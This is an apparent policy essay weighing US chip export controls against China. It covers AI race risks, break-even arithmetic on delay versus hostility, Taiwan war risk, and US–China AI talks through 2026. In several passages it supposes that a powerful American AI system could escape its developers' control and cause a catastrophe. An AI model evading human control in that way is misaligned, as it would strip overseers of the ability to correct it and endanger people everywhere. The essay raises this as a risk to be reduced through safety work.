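Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country racing to build AI far more capable than people faces three dangers: it might lose the race, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing, so American policy meant to win a race could provoke one.

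*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that the winner of a race might not gain a decisive advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects that giving up safety oversight for a short-lived lead means accepting "permanent risks for temporary benefits".

These are arguments against racing, and a government could withhold chips from a rival while strictly regulating its own companies. They count against chip controls only if the controls make China race harder or the United States uses its lead to go faster. China's apparent restraint is also hard to interpret, because a shortage of chips may look like a choice not to race.

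Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to decide it, contrary to an assumption that Amodei shares with opponents of regulation. The argument is plausible for rules on testing and reporting. If it is right, the United States can adopt such rules with or without chip controls, and competition with China is a poor reason to skip them. A six-month pause would set the country back much more.

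### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The Soviet Union wasted much of the technology it obtained, but China has a long record of improving on foreign technology. Lind and Mastanduno note that China now accounts for about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and supplies 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. A smuggled machine is therefore worth more to China than it was to the Soviet Union, so the Soviet record understates both the damage from each leak and the loss to China from each machine the controls stop.

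China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and of chip-design software, reportedly because China had agreed to loosen its own controls on minerals. Liu and Lee mention another response, a complaint to the World Trade Organization. They argue that commercial AI chips do not qualify for trade law's national security exception.

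A stolen bomb design stays useful for decades, but AI developers need hundreds of thousands of chips and must keep buying them, because newer chips do the same work with less time and electricity. Amodei said that the chip controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that a million would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is hard to hide. He was probably right about smuggling, but Chinese companies seem to have reached that scale by renting chips.

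A finished model is easier to steal than a million chips because its weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy can skip the expensive training. China's physicists had to wait for uranium after they had designed a bomb, but a country that stole a model would have the equivalent of both the design and the uranium. It would still need chips to run the model, and a chip shortage would limit how many copies it could use. Chip controls therefore cannot protect a lead in models unless companies also guard their weights. Developers also give that lead away when they release their weights openly.

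The most important difference is that the leader's own AI may be dangerous. A Chinese bomb threatened other countries mainly because of what China might do with it, whereas an AI that escapes its developers' control could cause a catastrophe wherever they built it. Denying chips to China reduces the danger from an American system of this kind only if its developers use the extra time for safety. Amodei said he would be happy for the Chinese company DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Many of these methods, like the idea behind permissive action links, can spread without any sale of hardware.

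### Why the date of dangerous AI matters

Under the break-even formula, denial lowers total risk if D(r1 − r0) > Hx. The delay, D, is useful only if dangerous AI arrives while China still depends on foreign chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI adds 1 percentage point of risk for each year that China also has it, and that the controls cause ten years of hostility.

| What happens | Delay to China | Risk avoided | Break-even hostility, per year |
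|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI comes first, and the controls hold China back two years | 2 years | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Dangerous AI comes first, but the controls gain only nine months | 0.75 years | 0.75 points | 0.075 points |
| Either could come first, with equal odds, and the delay would be two years | 1 year on average | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| China becomes self-sufficient first | None | None | 0 |

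In the last case any added hostility makes the controls harmful. They would do worse still if they had sped up China's self-sufficiency.

In 2025 Amodei expected the critical years to fall between 2026 and 2030, and thought that China would need 10 to 15 years to catch up in chips. If he is right on both, the controls will hold China back through the critical years. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts suggests that they may not. Rendall and colleagues report that the experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, many years after Amodei expects China to have caught up. But they add that expected dates have since moved much closer, and that many people now expect such AI within a decade.

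Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) used the same reasoning to support selling China better chips. It cited Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who had argued for the tightest enforceable controls if superintelligence is within reach and China is racing towards it. The commentary held that AI progress had stalled. Progress has since accelerated, and AI now does much of the work of building new AI, so the argument from timing, which is sound, now supports the controls.

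If dangerous systems arrive soon, the leader's behaviour also matters more. Suppose the first dangerous American system has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and six months of safety work would cut this to 8 percent. That 2-point reduction would equal the benefit of the two-year delay in the table. If fear of China instead led the developers to skip precautions and the chance rose to 12 percent, the increase would cancel the benefit of the delay.

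### Taiwan and the conditions of 1941

Some people fear that the chip controls could help cause a war over Taiwan, because China claims the island and TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips there. When Japan attacked in 1941, its oil would last two years at most, its leaders saw no acceptable way to end the oil embargo, and it could seize oilfields nearby.

China faces no such deadline, because its chips keep working and its own factories make more. It could face one if it couldn't get its chipmaking equipment repaired. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the Trump administration has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML from servicing equipment in Chinese factories. A complete ban on servicing would be more like an oil embargo than the ban on selling new chips is.

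Beijing also has other options. The United States has licensed sales of some advanced chips to China without demanding that it give up territory, as it demanded of Japan. Chinese companies have ordered few of these chips.

Seizing Taiwan would probably not give China working chip factories, but a war could stop those factories from supplying the United States. A Chinese government that expected to lose an AI race might see cutting off that supply as a way to improve its chances, a motive Japan did not have in the Dutch East Indies. The export controls also reduce what China would lose if the factories stopped, since it cannot legally buy most of their best AI chips. Copeland's trade expectations theory is an argument for leaving China some stake in the factories.

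The nearest equivalent to Japan's shrinking oil stock would be evidence that American AI had begun to improve itself so quickly that China could never catch up. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would lead China to attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks or strikes on data centers might fail, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side could badly misjudge the other's strength.

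The risk of war over Taiwan grows if the controls succeed, because a larger American lead gives China more reason to fear waiting. At present the controls are probably a small part of that risk, because China's claim is much older than the AI industry and the chip rules don't force Beijing to decide by a particular date.

### Chip controls and the talks of 2024–26

The best evidence that the controls have blocked talks on AI safety is an account of a 2024 meeting in Geneva. *MAD problem*, a press article, cites people familiar with the talks who said that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. The account is anonymous and one-sided, and the article also quotes a former American official who thinks that China's stated concern about AI safety is for show. If so, lifting the controls might have achieved nothing. Even with the controls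 in place, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The two governments made more progress in 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September they agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

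These agreements came after Washington loosened the controls by licensing better chips from December 2025, but a later agreement followed a tightening, which makes it harder to credit the loosening. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the renting of chips abroad. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The leaders still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The US treasury secretary said they agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

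New chip restrictions therefore did not stop the two governments from agreeing on a principle that required little of them. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the principle would work. An agreement to limit training or admit inspectors would require much more trust, and the talks so far do not show whether the chip controls would prevent one. Another obstacle is that the American president has ruled out international rules, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

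Some supporters want to keep the controls partly as leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes nuclear-style institutions for AI, argues that countries that control the chip supply can later use that control for other goals. Iran's 2015 agreement is a precedent for trading access for limits and inspections. But in the clearest exchange so far, the United States reportedly gave up chip restrictions for minerals and got nothing in return that improved safety. Lind and Mastanduno object that a control meant to weaken a rival's military loses its purpose once officials start trading it away.

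Rented computing may be the best thing to offer Chinese companies. Amodei pointed out that a provider can cut off rented chips at once, while a buyer who has chips can keep training new models. Washington could license large rentals to Chinese companies that accept safety tests and report dangerous incidents, and end the rentals if the companies broke the terms. It could use the licences that the November rule requires for this purpose as well as for denying access.
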